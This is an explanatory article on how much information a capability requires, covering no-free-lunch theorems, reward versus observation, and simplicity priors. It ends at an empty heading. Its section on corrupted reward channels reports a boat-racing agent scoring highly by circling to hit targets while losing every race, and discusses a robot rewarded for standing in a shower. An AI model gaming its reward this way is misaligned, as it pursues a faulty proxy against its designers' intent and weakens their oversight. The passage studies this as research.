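# What information acquiring a capability requires: no-free-lunch theorems, reward, and how skills are encoded

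## What it means for a capability to require information

A capability, or skill, is the ability to succeed at some kind of task far more often than random action would. Chess programs have skills in this sense, as do spiders that build webs and language models that repair faulty code. Each acts in a way that suits its surroundings, where most other ways of acting would have failed. Researchers in cybernetics, search theory and machine learning explain this match in terms of information, and they ask how much information a skill requires and where it can come from. Part of the answer comes from the no-free-lunch theorems, which show in various forms that no method of learning or search is best on every possible problem. A narrower dispute is whether a skill can arise only from information about which actions are rewarded.

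An agent's *environment* is whatever responds to its actions with observations and rewards, such as a chessboard and an opponent. A *reward* is a number that scores how well an action or a whole attempt turned out. A *policy* is a rule that determines which action the agent takes in each situation, and a capability is a property of a policy. *Reward information* is information about how a given environment rewards particular actions. A person can have it without receiving a reward, for instance by reading the rules of a game.

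*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a language model's capability using a measure of the behaviour, averaged over a range of questions and prompts. The model has the capability if this average stays significantly above a baseline, even when the wording changes slightly. The paper distinguishes latent capabilities, which a suitable prompt or steering the model can bring out, from absent ones, which only further training can supply.

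Information is measured in bits. A person gains one bit by learning which of two equally likely possibilities holds. Two bits settle a choice among four such possibilities, and 20 bits settle a choice among 1,048,576. The count depends on the alternatives as well as on the answer. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby (1956) imagined needing a plumber, knowing only two, and deciding to ring Green, which is a selection of one bit. A secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 others in the directory. The secretary has selected the same man, but from many more alternatives, so this selection is 15.6 bits.

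The same paper explains why skill requires information even though right answers are easy to produce. The identity cos²x + sin²x = 1 has 13 symbols. If each could have been any of 50 letters and signs, 73 binary digits are enough to encode the identity. Ashby calculated that the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, if their turns to left and right are read as binary digits, produce that code more than a hundred thousand times a second. A doodling child might also write the identity, but this would not make the child a mathematician, because the child would write false variants just as readily. Leaving out the false variants takes information. Five years later, in *What is an intelligent machine?* (1961), Ashby described this as a limit on both brains and computers, writing that selection better than chance comes "only as a consequence of information received and processed".

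### A lock with twenty choices

Suppose a lock opens only after the right sequence of 20 left-or-right choices. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences, so picking out the right one takes 20 bits. The reward is 1 if the lock opens and 0 otherwise, and random guessing succeeds about once in a million attempts. How hard the skill is to acquire depends almost entirely on how the learner gets the 20 bits.

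A learner who sees only "open" or "shut" can do no better than try the sequences without repeating any. The right one is equally likely to turn up at any point in the run, so the average is 524,288.5 attempts. Search theorists call this problem Needle, after the needle in the haystack. *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021) reports a proof by Droste, Jansen and Wegener that, for *n* choices, no method that learns only from the scores of its attempts can guarantee an average below 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 0.5. Failures reveal very little. The first "shut" rules out one sequence among more than a million, which provides slightly more than a millionth of a bit of information.

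Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, use such locks as test problems for this reason. In the version that *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning from Offline Observation Alone* (2024) describes, one wrong action ruins the rest of the attempt, and choosing actions at random for *H* steps reaches the goal with probability 10⁻ᴴ.

Suppose a display now shows the number of the first wrong step. If it shows 5, the first four choices were right and the fifth was wrong. Each choice has only two options, so the learner now knows the right answer for five of the 20 choices after a single attempt. The learner keeps the first four, switches the fifth and guesses the rest again. A choice causes a failed attempt only if the learner guesses it wrong, which happens half the time, so the learner fails ten times on average before succeeding. That makes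 11 attempts on average and 21 at most. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018), a survey, gives the general result for *n* choices with this kind of feedback, which is at most *n* + 1 attempts and around *n*/2 on average.

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) describes a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. Opening it by blind search would take fifty billion billion trials on average. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to 500.

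A learner who watches someone open the 20-choice lock and remembers the sequence needs no failed attempts, because one demonstration carries all 20 bits. A machine whose program already contains the sequence does not need the demonstration either. In both cases, somebody else had the bits first. That person may have found the sequence after half a million attempts, taken the lock apart and read it off the mechanism, or chosen it as the locksmith.

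A learner's *prior*, or inductive bias, is what it assumes or favours before seeing any data, and this also changes the count. Suppose the learner assumes that the locksmith used the same ten choices twice. Only 1,024 sequences fit, so trying them blindly, one by one, takes 512.5 attempts on average instead of half a million. The assumption supplies ten of the 20 bits if it is true, but if it is false, a learner who tries only those sequences will never open the lock.

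Even with the helpful display, the learner relied on prior knowledge of which step its number referred to. The problem is harder if the display gives only the count of right choices before the first error and the learner does not know the order in which the lock checks them. According to the survey, it then takes on the order of *n* log log *n* attempts, which grows faster than *n*.

### The essay "Where do you get your capabilities from?"

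Simon traced all selectivity in problem solving to "some kind of feedback of information from the environment", whether it comes from the search under way or from earlier experience with similar problems. A similar thought lies behind *Where do you get your capabilities from?*, an essay by a writer who goes by the name tailcalled on LessWrong, a forum for discussion of rationality and AI. The essay starts from the observation that the world has structure, so that certain subtasks come up again and again. An AI system can have capabilities only if some process has encoded solutions to those subtasks in it. For any proposed design, tailcalled wants to know which process that is, and lists the candidates:

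- **Ordinary programming.** The programmer notices the common subtasks and writes an algorithm for each. This draws on the programmer's own, more advanced skills, and there are too many subtasks for anyone to cover by hand.
- **Consequentialism.** Some search process considers what different options would lead to and selects one that works.
- **Imitation.** Humans already do useful things, so a system can acquire skills by copying them. GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, picked up from human text that Berlin is the capital of Germany, and that the correct sum tends to follow "2+2".
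- **Human feedback.** People rated texts that ChatGPT had produced, and OpenAI adjusted the model towards the texts they rated highly.
- **Prediction of the world.** A system that learns to predict video, say, mostly copies no skilled agent. It builds a map of how events unfold, which is useful to anything that has to foresee the effects of its actions.

In tailcalled's essay, "consequentialism" means selecting actions or policies for their actual or predicted results, rather than the ethical view that results alone make an act right or wrong. The essay applies the word to evolution, markets, human planning, reinforcement learning and gradient descent, which adjusts a neural network's parameters in small steps to reduce its error.

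That last item blurs the contrast between imitation and consequentialism. OpenAI trained GPT-3 by gradient descent, so on the broad usage imitation is a form of consequentialism too. The two can still be distinguished, but only by which results do the selecting. GPT-3's training selected for accuracy in predicting text, and nobody tried out the actions that the text described to see whether they worked. Prediction error measures how well a model matches its data, while reward information concerns how an environment responds to what an agent does. A model can get plenty of information from prediction error without getting any information about an environment's responses in the form of reward.

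Human feedback is a mixed case, as tailcalled points out. A rater who marks down a harmful suggestion does so by reasoning about what would happen, much as a programmer does, rather than by carrying it out and observing the harm. In other versions, the system acts in the real world or in a simulation and is scored on the outcome. tailcalled distinguishes these versions by whether people evaluate the action or its outcome. The essay describes Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, as a combination of sources: imitation gave the model the ability to recognise descriptions of harm, and training then used the model's own verdicts to select against harmful answers.

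Selection by *predicted* results also needs a model to make the predictions, and the search does not supply one. A commenter under the essay argued that consequentialism uses models of the world but never produces them. tailcalled mostly agreed, with an exception for "intrinsic curiosity", where researchers use reward to send a system to places where its model fails so that it can collect better data. Even then, the improvement to the model comes from the data. A process can therefore be thoroughly consequentialist and still get most of its information from plain observation.

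The essay nevertheless concludes that all capabilities have a consequentialist root. One of its two reasons is theoretical. By the no-free-lunch theorems, tailcalled writes, capabilities depend on fit with the environment, so whatever develops them has to take in information about what the environment supports. From this "informational point of view", consequentialism seems necessary to tailcalled.

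### Three readings of the claim

The first half of that argument is hard to dispute, and the lock bears it out. The second half moves from "information about the environment" to selection by results, and it is easy to slide from there to reward. The claim that a capability requires reward information could mean any of the following:

1. The information must exist somewhere in the skill's history.
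2. The system that has the skill must itself receive the information as reward.
3. The information must keep arriving if the skill is to grow.

These can have different answers, and the lock already pulls them apart.

On the historical reading, all four ways of acquiring the skill meet the requirement. The learner who copies a demonstration and the machine with the sequence in its code both depend on someone who knew which sequence the lock rewards. A model that learns from protein sequences also meets it. The model copies no human expert, but natural selection has filtered those sequences by whether the organisms carrying them survived.

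Luck is a partial exception. If a factory wired a random sequence into each of a million machines, about one of them would open the lock every time. But nobody could tell which one without information about the lock, so the case is like that of Ashby's doodling child.

On this reading, a capability requires less than tailcalled concludes. The locksmith who chose the combination knows which sequence opens the lock without having tried any or searched for one. The bits are in the skill's history, but selection by results did not put them there. To show that every capability has a consequentialist root, one would have to show that real skills are not acquired in anything like the way the locksmith's was, and counting bits cannot show that.

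The systems with the copied sequence and the programmed one did not themselves receive the information as reward. Even an agent that does receive rewards can get most of its information in another way. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) includes a test in which a language model has to guess a three-digit code. The task description states that no digit repeats, which cuts the possible codes from 1,000 to 720 before the first guess. After each guess, the agent learns whether each digit is in the right position, in the wrong one, or absent from the code. The reward stays at zero until the agent guesses the code. An agent that used the reward alone would need about 360 guesses on average, so nearly all the useful information reaches the agent as observation.

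The same message could also have come as reward. If the display on the 20-choice lock awarded one point for each correct choice before the first error, the learner would get exactly the same information as from the number of the wrong step. On this reading, the dispute is about the channel. The channel matters a lot in practice, because training methods differ in which channels they can use, but it doesn't change how many bits the skill takes.

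A copied sequence opens a lock only while the combination stays the same. If a twenty-first binary choice is added, the copier has to guess it, because the original demonstration did not contain that bit. *TorsionNet* (2020), a paper on searching for the shapes that molecules take up, uses a series of binary locks of increasing length, each of which gives a reward only at its last step. Solving the longest lock directly by random exploration takes on the order of 2ᵀ samples for *T* steps. If each lock keeps the previous lock's choices and adds one, a learner who carries the old sequence forward needs at most two attempts per lock to find the one bit that the old sequence does not supply.

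The learner could get the missing bit by trial, from another demonstration, or by looking at the mechanism. If the learner had noticed that the locksmith always follows the same rule, and could work out the next choice from the earlier ones, no bit would be missing. How much information about old locks helps with a new one depends on what the locks have in common. If the locksmith sets every choice by tossing a coin, the earlier choices don't help the learner predict the next one.

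## What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

Some no-free-lunch theorems compare methods by their average performance over all problems. If every possible assignment of payoffs is equally likely, an agent can learn nothing about unseen payoffs from the ones it has seen, so no way of using the evidence does better on average than any other. Other versions prove only that each method fails on some problem, which is a much weaker result.

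### The theorem for search

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, consider a finite set *X* of candidates, a finite set *Y* of possible scores, and a payoff function *f* that assigns a score to each candidate. There are |*Y*|^|*X*| such functions. A search algorithm picks a candidate, sees its score, and uses everything seen so far to pick another candidate that it has not yet tried. For any two algorithms *a* and *b*, and any sequence of scores *y*₁, …, *y*ₘ, the theorem is that

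Σ_f P(*y*₁, …, *y*ₘ | *f*, *a*) = Σ_f P(*y*₁, …, *y*ₘ | *f*, *b*),

where the sum runs over all payoff functions. If the algorithms don't randomise, each side is simply the number of functions on which the algorithm would see exactly those scores in that order. Since the numbers agree for every sequence, any measure of performance that depends only on the scores, such as the best score after *m* tries, has the same average for both algorithms.

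If a machine has three buttons and each pays either 0 or 1, there are eight possible machines. After a player presses the left button and it pays 1, four remain possible. The middle button pays 1 on two of those four, as does the right button, so the first payout doesn't help the player choose which button to press next.

The table compares two methods. The fixed method presses the left, middle and right buttons in that order. The adaptive method presses the middle button first, then the left if the middle button gave a reward and the right if it didn't, and presses the remaining button last.

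| Payoffs (left, middle, right) | Scores seen by the fixed method | Scores seen by the adaptive method |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Across the eight machines, each method produces all eight score sequences once, but not always on the same machines. The adaptive method does better than the other if only the right button pays, and worse if only the left one does. Over all eight machines, the two methods tie on every measure. For example, each finds a paying button within two presses on six of the eight machines.

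The general proof repeats the same step. At each stage, the payoff functions still possible are those that agree with the scores seen so far. Whichever untried candidate the algorithm picks next, every score occurs there in an equal share of these functions. Every sequence of *m* scores therefore arises from |*Y*|^(|*X*|−*m*) functions, whatever the algorithm. The result also covers randomised algorithms, because each is a mixture of deterministic ones. Averaged over all payoff functions, hill climbing, which moves to the best-scoring neighbour of its current candidate, is therefore no better at finding high scores than an algorithm that moves to the worst-scoring neighbour.

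The ban on repeated tries matters a lot for agents that earn rewards. Suppose the player presses twice and keeps the winnings from both presses. Pressing two different buttons earns 1 on average over the eight machines. Repeating the first button if it paid, and switching if it did not, earns 1.25. So a player can profit from experience by repeating what worked, even when all eight machines are equally likely. This does not contradict the theorem, because Wolpert and Macready count only distinct tries. Their result covers finding good candidates but not the benefit of returning to them.

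### How much the equal weighting matters

The theorem assumes that all payoff functions are equally likely, which few people believe is true in practice. In 2001, Schumacher, Vose and Whitley worked out how much of this assumption the theorem needs. A set of payoff functions is *closed under permutation* if reshuffling the scores of any function in it among the candidates always produces a function in the set. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions* (Igel and Toussaint, 2004) states the sharpened theorem: all algorithms perform equally when averaged uniformly over a finite set of functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation.

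The 20-choice lock that only opens or stays shut satisfies this condition. Each possible lock gives one sequence a score of 1 and all others 0, and reshuffling the scores produces another such lock, so no order of trying the sequences is better than any other.

A lock whose display helps the learner does not satisfy this condition. For example, a lock with two binary choices might score each attempt by the number of right choices before the first error. One sequence then scores 2, one scores 1, and two score 0. These scores can be distributed over the four sequences in 12 ways, but only four describe a possible lock, because the sequence that scores 1 must have the same first choice as the right one. A learner who knows this needs two attempts on average to find the right sequence. If all 12 distributions were equally likely, every method would need 2.5 on average.

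Few sets of payoff functions are closed under permutation. The three-button machine has 255 non-empty sets, of which 15 are closed. With four buttons, 31 of 65,535 are closed. Igel and Toussaint (2001) proved in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold* that closed sets make up a negligible share in general, and they argue that the kinds of problems people face in practice are unlikely to be closed.

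The theorem still matters in practice when a set of problems isn't closed, because the lack of closure implies only that some algorithm beats some other on some measure, not which one. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) stresses that evidence that some real problems are more likely than others does not, by itself, justify any particular algorithm. He supports this with another theorem, which shows that all algorithms also do equally well when averaged over every possible way of weighting the problems. To benefit from structure in the world, a designer has to know what the structure is or happen to build an algorithm that suits it.

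### Learning from examples

In supervised learning, a system sees examples with the right answers and must then answer new cases. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, showed that for any two learning algorithms, each makes fewer errors than the other on, loosely speaking, the same number of target functions. Only errors on cases outside the training data count, so an algorithm gains nothing by remembering the examples. The ban on repeated tries in search has the same purpose.

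Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate the result with someone who eats oatmeal on three mornings and tries to predict each time whether it will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the previous mornings. There are eight possible histories and 128 prediction rules. Every rule makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in another three, and three errors in the remaining one. A rule that predicts the oatmeal will be the same as yesterday therefore has the same overall record as a rule that predicts the opposite.

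The result also applies to methods for choosing between algorithms. In cross-validation, a researcher holds back part of the data, trains several algorithms on the rest, and keeps the one that does best on the part held back. "Anti-cross-validation" keeps the one that does worst. Averaged over all targets with equal weight, the two methods generalise equally well. Wolpert admits that it is hard to produce a target on which anti-cross-validation wins, and hard to imagine a scientist who would use it. But he argues that anyone who prefers cross-validation is making an assumption about which targets are likely, and that nobody has managed to write this assumption down.

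The results so far depend on scoring each answer as right or wrong. Wolpert (1995) noted that algorithms do differ when errors are squared. Suppose the true answer is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A guess of ½ always has a squared error of ¼, while a guess of 0 or 1 has an average squared error of ½. An algorithm that guesses ½ therefore does better without having learned anything from the data.

Textbooks often present a worst-case theorem instead. In the version by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald discuss, the learner's training sample is at most half as large as the number of possible cases. For every such learner, there is a task on which its expected error rate is at least ¼, even though another learner gets the same task completely right. The proof uses the uniform average only as a step towards this result. If all cases are equally likely and all labellings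 of them have equal weight, the learner has seen at most half the cases and gets half of the rest wrong on average, so its average error rate is at least ¼. At least one labelling must therefore give an error rate of ¼ or more. The other learner can be one that outputs this labelling whatever data it sees.

The conclusion that every learner fails on some task is weaker than the conclusion that all learners are equal on average. It requires no assumption about how likely each task is, and it doesn't specify how many tasks a learner fails on. It also allows one learner to be better than another.

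*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) goes further and shows that failures vastly outnumber successes, again without putting probabilities on tasks. The learner sees an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, one bit at a time, and predicts the next bit. It succeeds if it eventually stops making mistakes. Every prediction rule succeeds on only countably many sequences (a numbered list could include them all) and fails on uncountably many. This is because once a rule has stopped making mistakes, its predictions determine the rest of the sequence. The rule and a finite opening string therefore determine each sequence it succeeds on, and there are only countably many such strings.

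Belot's learners are not all equal, though. Given any rule and a sequence it fails on, a new rule can predict that sequence for as long as the data match it, then follow the old rule once they don't. The new rule succeeds wherever the old one did and also on that sequence, so every rule has a better one. Other pairs of rules have no successes in common, such as any rule and the one that always predicts the opposite.

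Belot gets a similar result with a more forgiving standard, which allows mistakes to continue as long as their share of all predictions shrinks to zero. Each rule then succeeds on uncountably many sequences, but these are still rare in the following sense. If two players take turns extending a sequence, each adding as many bits as they like, the second can always make the rule fail, whatever the first does. The result doesn't imply that real sequences are produced by an opponent trying to make the rule fail.

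### Agents that act over many steps

Most capabilities involve a series of actions, where later situations depend on earlier choices. The averaging argument carries over. Think of an environment as a table with an entry for every history of actions and responses that ends in an action. The entry gives the environment's response, which is an observation and a reward. Suppose the agent takes *T* actions, and every way of filling in the table has equal weight. Each action leads to an entry that the agent has not seen before, because its history is now longer than any it had earlier. All responses are equally common at that entry, whatever the agent has observed so far. If *r̄* is the plain average of the reward over all possible responses and *N* is the number of environments, then

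(1/*N*) Σ_e E[*r*₁ + … + *r*_T | *e*, *π*] = *T* · *r̄*

for every policy *π*, including one that acts at random.

With two buttons, rewards of 0 or 1 and two presses, the table has two entries for the first press and eight for the second, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 environments. A policy uses only two of the ten entries in any one run. Each of the four possible reward sequences therefore occurs in 256 environments, and the policy's total reward averages 1 across all of them.

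Sticking with a button that paid no longer gives an advantage. That strategy earned 1.25 on the three-button machines because a button that paid once always paid again. In the table of histories, a second press of the same button has its own entry, which can hold any payoff. Even repeating a success therefore relies on the assumption that the environment will keep behaving as it did.

Wolpert and Macready prove a related theorem about payoff functions that change between tries. Averaged over all the ways the function can change, every algorithm does equally well from the second try onwards. If the agent knows how the function changes, some algorithms can do better than others. Suppose the payoffs are arranged in a row and all move one place to the right after each try. An agent that also moves one place to the right gets the same payoff every time, so it can stay with a good payoff and abandon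 a bad one.

### When the reward signal may be wrong

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) drops the earlier assumption that the agent can trust the rewards it sees. It distinguishes the true reward, which reflects what the designers want, from the observed reward, which a faulty sensor or a badly chosen score may have distorted. In one example, an agent in a boat-racing game earned a high observed reward by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets over and over, but it lost every race.

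The theorem concerns *regret*, how much less true reward an agent gets than the best policy would in the same environment. If any true reward function and any distortion are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1. In the mirror environment, every true reward *r* becomes 1 − *r*, and the distortion changes to keep the observed rewards the same. The agent can't tell the two environments apart, so it behaves identically in both. If it earns a true total of *G* over *t* steps in the original, it earns *t* − *G* in the mirror image. Let *M* and *m* be the most and the least that any policy could earn in the original. The best total in the mirror image is then *t* − *m*. The agent's regret is *M* − *G* in the original and *G* − *m* in the mirror image. These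 add up to *M* − *m*, the regret of the worst policy in the original, so at least one of them is half of that or more. Choosing the environment where *M* − *m* is largest gives the theorem.

Everitt and colleagues imagine a household robot that gets the maximum reward for standing in the shower. The shower may have short-circuited the robot's sensor, but the robot can't rule out that its designers really do want it in the shower and that the reward for baking cakes is the false one. More reward of the same kind won't show which explanation is right.

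Everitt and colleagues then assume that the reward signal is accurate in some situations and wrong in only a limited number of others. Even under this assumption, agents that start from prior beliefs and try to correct for the distortion can end up with nearly the maximum regret. The researchers find it more promising to give the agent richer data, for instance by letting it learn values from stories. An observed reward therefore provides information about the true reward only if something connects the two, and the signal alone cannot establish that connection.

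### From success to fit

The theorems do support tailcalled's claim that capabilities depend on a fit with the environment. Wolpert writes an algorithm's expected performance as a sum over payoff functions,

expected performance = Σ_f P(*f*) · E(Φ | *f*, *m*, *a*),

where P(*f*) is the probability of facing the function *f*, and E(Φ | *f*, *m*, *a*) is how well the algorithm *a* does on it in *m* tries. The probabilities describe the world and contain nothing about the algorithm, while the performance figures describe the algorithm and contain nothing about the world. The sum is high when the algorithm does well on the functions that are likely to come up. Since every algorithm has the same average over all functions, one that does better than average where it is used must do worse than average elsewhere. The same goes for a policy that succeeds far more often than chance in its environment.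 Many other conceivable environments would defeat it.

But the formula has no term for the algorithm's history. A policy shaped by training, one written by a programmer and one produced by luck from a random number generator all have the same expected performance if they take the same actions. Wolpert and Macready say that effective search without built-in knowledge relies on a "fortuitous matching" between algorithm and problem. They also describe a match that did not come from luck, between the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities) and the algorithms researchers have developed for it over years. Those algorithms suit the instances that interest researchers because people who had studied the problem built in that fit, not because the algorithms received rewards.

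So we can infer from a system's success that it fits its environment, but the theorems don't imply that it was trained on reward. Nor do they imply tailcalled's broader conclusion that every capability has a consequentialist root. They also don't measure how well the system fits, which takes a separate calculation in bits.

The theorems count against the idea that reward alone could be enough. A player who gets a payout from the left button learns nothing about the middle one without assuming some link between them, and the multi-step version shows that the payout doesn't even guarantee a second one from the left. So if a system learns from reward and then copes with situations it never met in training, it must also be relying on something other than reward, such as how its designers set up its learning process.

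Sterkenburg and Grünwald distinguish *data-only* algorithms, which take only data as input, from *model-dependent* ones, which also need a model, meaning a set of hypotheses that the user is prepared to consider. Many standard methods are model-dependent on their account. Bayesian learning, for example, uses data to update a prior probability distribution, and without a prior it has no output. The no-free-lunch theorems rule out a data-only algorithm that succeeds whenever some other data-only algorithm does. It is still possible to prove that a method makes good use of whatever model it receives, and in this sense cross-validation is better justified than its opposite.

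The paper also objects to the uniform average itself. Giving all labellings of unseen cases equal weight assumes that past cases carry no information about future ones. Learning is then impossible, so it is unsurprising that all learners do equally badly. The forum explainer *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies* similarly compares the assumption to generating a function's values by rolling a die. It concludes that the theorem has basically nothing to do with artificial general intelligence, because inventing a technology is not like guessing die rolls.

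Wolpert concedes part of this in his 2020 account, where he writes that the theorems give no support to a uniform distribution, which he treats as a tool for comparing algorithms. But he still thinks that anyone who prefers one algorithm to another needs an argument about which problems are likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert has to justify the uniform weighting before he can call all algorithms equivalent. They seem right, since a uniform weighting needs justification as much as any other. Both sides agree that data alone never determine how a learner should treat cases it has not seen, and this matters more for the origin of capabilities than their disagreement does.

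Giving a learner a model doesn't make the assumption behind it true, and a guarantee that the learner will find the best hypothesis in the model is of little use if every hypothesis in it is bad. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that the choice of model must itself be justified. That justification may rest on earlier inductions, which have their own assumptions, and they don't claim to have ended this regress. Some researchers hope to end it with a general preference for simple hypotheses, but Wolpert counts that preference as one more assumption about which problems are likely.

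## What assuming a simple world adds, and what it leaves open

The usual reply to the no-free-lunch theorems is that real problems are not a random sample of all possible ones. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) point out that if every sequence is equally likely, a million 1s in a row are as likely to be followed by a 0 as by another 1. Almost anyone would bet on another 1, relying on Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. Several researchers have tried to turn this preference into a precise assumption that a learner could apply to any problem.

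### Measuring simplicity

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of some data *x*, written *K*(*x*), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs *x*. A string of a million 1s has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly needs a program of about a million bits that contains nearly the whole record. Most strings are like the coin tosses, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. At most one string in 512 has a program ten or more bits shorter than itself.

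Complexity depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. A program written for one language also runs in another if a translator is added in front of it, so the shortest programs in the two languages differ in length by at most the length of a translator.

The *universal prior*, which goes back to work by Ray Solomonoff in 1964, gives each *x* a weight of roughly 2^(−*K*(*x*)). Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight, so a hypothesis that is ten bits simpler than another gets about a thousand times as much weight. This weight is nearly the same as the probability that a computer outputs *x* when its program is chosen by coin tosses. The prior therefore comes from weighting programs evenly, instead of weighting problems evenly as the no-free-lunch theorems do. Predicting by updating this prior on data is called Solomonoff induction. No computer can do it exactly, because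 no general method can tell which programs will ever finish.

### Learning from examples

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, argue that this one bias is enough for every problem with structure. They first prove that some algorithm beats chance on unseen cases if the universal prior weights the problems. The proof relies on the rule "every case is a 1", which is so simple that it keeps a fixed share of the weight however many cases there are. An algorithm that has seen all but a few of the cases, and found only 1s, can bet on 1 for the rest. They call this result "extremely weak" because the algorithm needs nearly all the data.

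Their second result is much stronger. The learner picks the simplest rule that fits its training examples and applies it to the remaining cases. If there are *n* cases, a random share *θ* of them come with labels, and *f* is the true rule, the learner's error rate on the rest is below roughly

2*K*(*f*) / (*θn*),

provided that *θ* is small, *n* is large and the cases themselves are easy to describe. For a 100-bit rule on a million cases, of which a tenth have labels, this gives 0.2%. The approximation leaves out two constants of perhaps 100 to 500 bits each, which would raise the figure to about 1% at worst. The number of labels the learner needs depends on the complexity of the rule, and hardly at all on how many cases there are.

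The proof works because a random selection of training cases has no short description. Suppose the learner's rule and the true rule are both simple but disagree on many cases. A short program could then list those cases. None of them can be in the training data, because the learner's rule fits all the training data. The list would therefore rule out many cases and shorten the description of the random selection, which is impossible.

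The bias therefore needs well-spread data. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, the right label for each of the 16 four-digit binary strings is its first digit. A learner that sees only the eight strings beginning with 0 will probably decide that every label is 0 and get the other eight wrong. The guarantee also disappears if the labels are random, because *K*(*f*) is then about as large as *n*. Lattimore and Hutter don't count this as a loss, since nobody expects to predict coin tosses. No computer can run their learner, which is a more serious limitation, though they suggest that compression programs could approximate it.

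### Searching for the best candidate

The universal prior helps much less with search. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) prove in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* that some search methods beat others under this prior once there are enough candidates. On the 20-choice lock, for example, it makes sense to try "always left" early, because that sequence is easier to describe than a typical one. But for every method, the average number of attempts still grows in proportion to the number of candidates, even with unlimited computing power.

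This is because the locks are simple to describe but hard to search. Describing one takes the 20 bits of its sequence, plus a fixed amount to say that every other sequence scores 0. An arbitrary table of "open" and "shut" for all 1,048,576 sequences would take about a million bits. Together, such locks hold at least some fixed positive share of the prior's weight, however long their sequences get. Every method has to try about half the sequences on average to open one.

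The minimum may be tiny. In one version of the theorem, a search method that takes 100 bits to describe gives a constant of around 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so with a million candidates the guaranteed minimum is far less than one attempt. Everitt and colleagues regard the linear growth as mainly of theoretical importance. It shows that a simple problem can be hard to search, but it doesn't rule out large gains in practice.

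The lock also shows why accurate prediction is not the same as skill. A learner that predicts "shut" for every sequence is wrong about only one sequence in a million but still can't open the lock.

### Do neural networks prefer simple data?

Goldblum and colleagues argue that real data are simple and that neural networks favour simple data too, which would explain why the same kinds of network work in so many fields. To test the first claim, they used a standard program to compress a collection of Amazon reviews, which came to 393.2 megabytes in its original order and 836.7 megabytes after they shuffled the data. For a collection of recorded speech, the figures were 8.36 and 9.69 gigabytes. Much of the structure in both collections was therefore in their order.

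They also trained networks designed for images on tables of data, including records of airline delays, by turning each column into a pixel. Neighbouring pixels were unrelated, so the networks' built-in assumptions about images did not help. The networks still predicted well on new cases, and a mathematical guarantee based on how far the trained networks could be compressed accounted for most of this performance.

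Goldblum and colleagues tested language models on number sequences generated from short formulas, such as (2 + *i*) × *i*, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the formula got longer, and larger versions of the model favoured simple sequences more strongly.

GPT-3 had already learned from a huge amount of text, so this could be a preference it picked up in training. The researchers therefore tested GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, with random parameters and no training. They had each version generate 100,000 sequences of 100 binary symbols and compared their average complexity with that of purely random sequences:

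| Source of the sequences | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Base | 98.00 | 60.81 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 97.99 | 48.41 |
| GPT-2 Large | 98.00 | 46.34 |
| Purely random | 98.36 | – |

The untrained models prefer simpler sequences, and with samples this large the preference is very unlikely to be chance. But measured against pure randomness, it is less than 1% as large as the trained models' preference. On this test, the trained models therefore learned nearly all of their preference from the training text. The result doesn't settle how strongly untrained networks prefer simplicity on other tasks, such as the tables, where networks learn a rule instead of generating symbols.

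Goldblum and colleagues also dispute the idea that a person must choose the right kind of model for each problem. Choosing among 100 million models takes less than 27 bits, so held-back data can provide enough information to make the choice. They calculate that with 20,000 held-back examples, there is a more than 99% chance that the chosen model's error rate on new cases will be within 3.4 percentage points of its error rate on those examples. This is a good argument for cross-validation, but it assumes that new cases come from the same source as the held-back ones.

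More recent work has tried to explain why networks might be biased towards simplicity. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) cites a 2025 proof by Jacot that links the overall size of a network's parameters to the size of a binary circuit that does the same job. If such results hold for the networks people use, training methods that keep parameters small also favour small circuits. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that the complexity of a single model always depends on a choice of language. It identifies no theorem that connects any such measure to success on new data.

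### Simple in which language?

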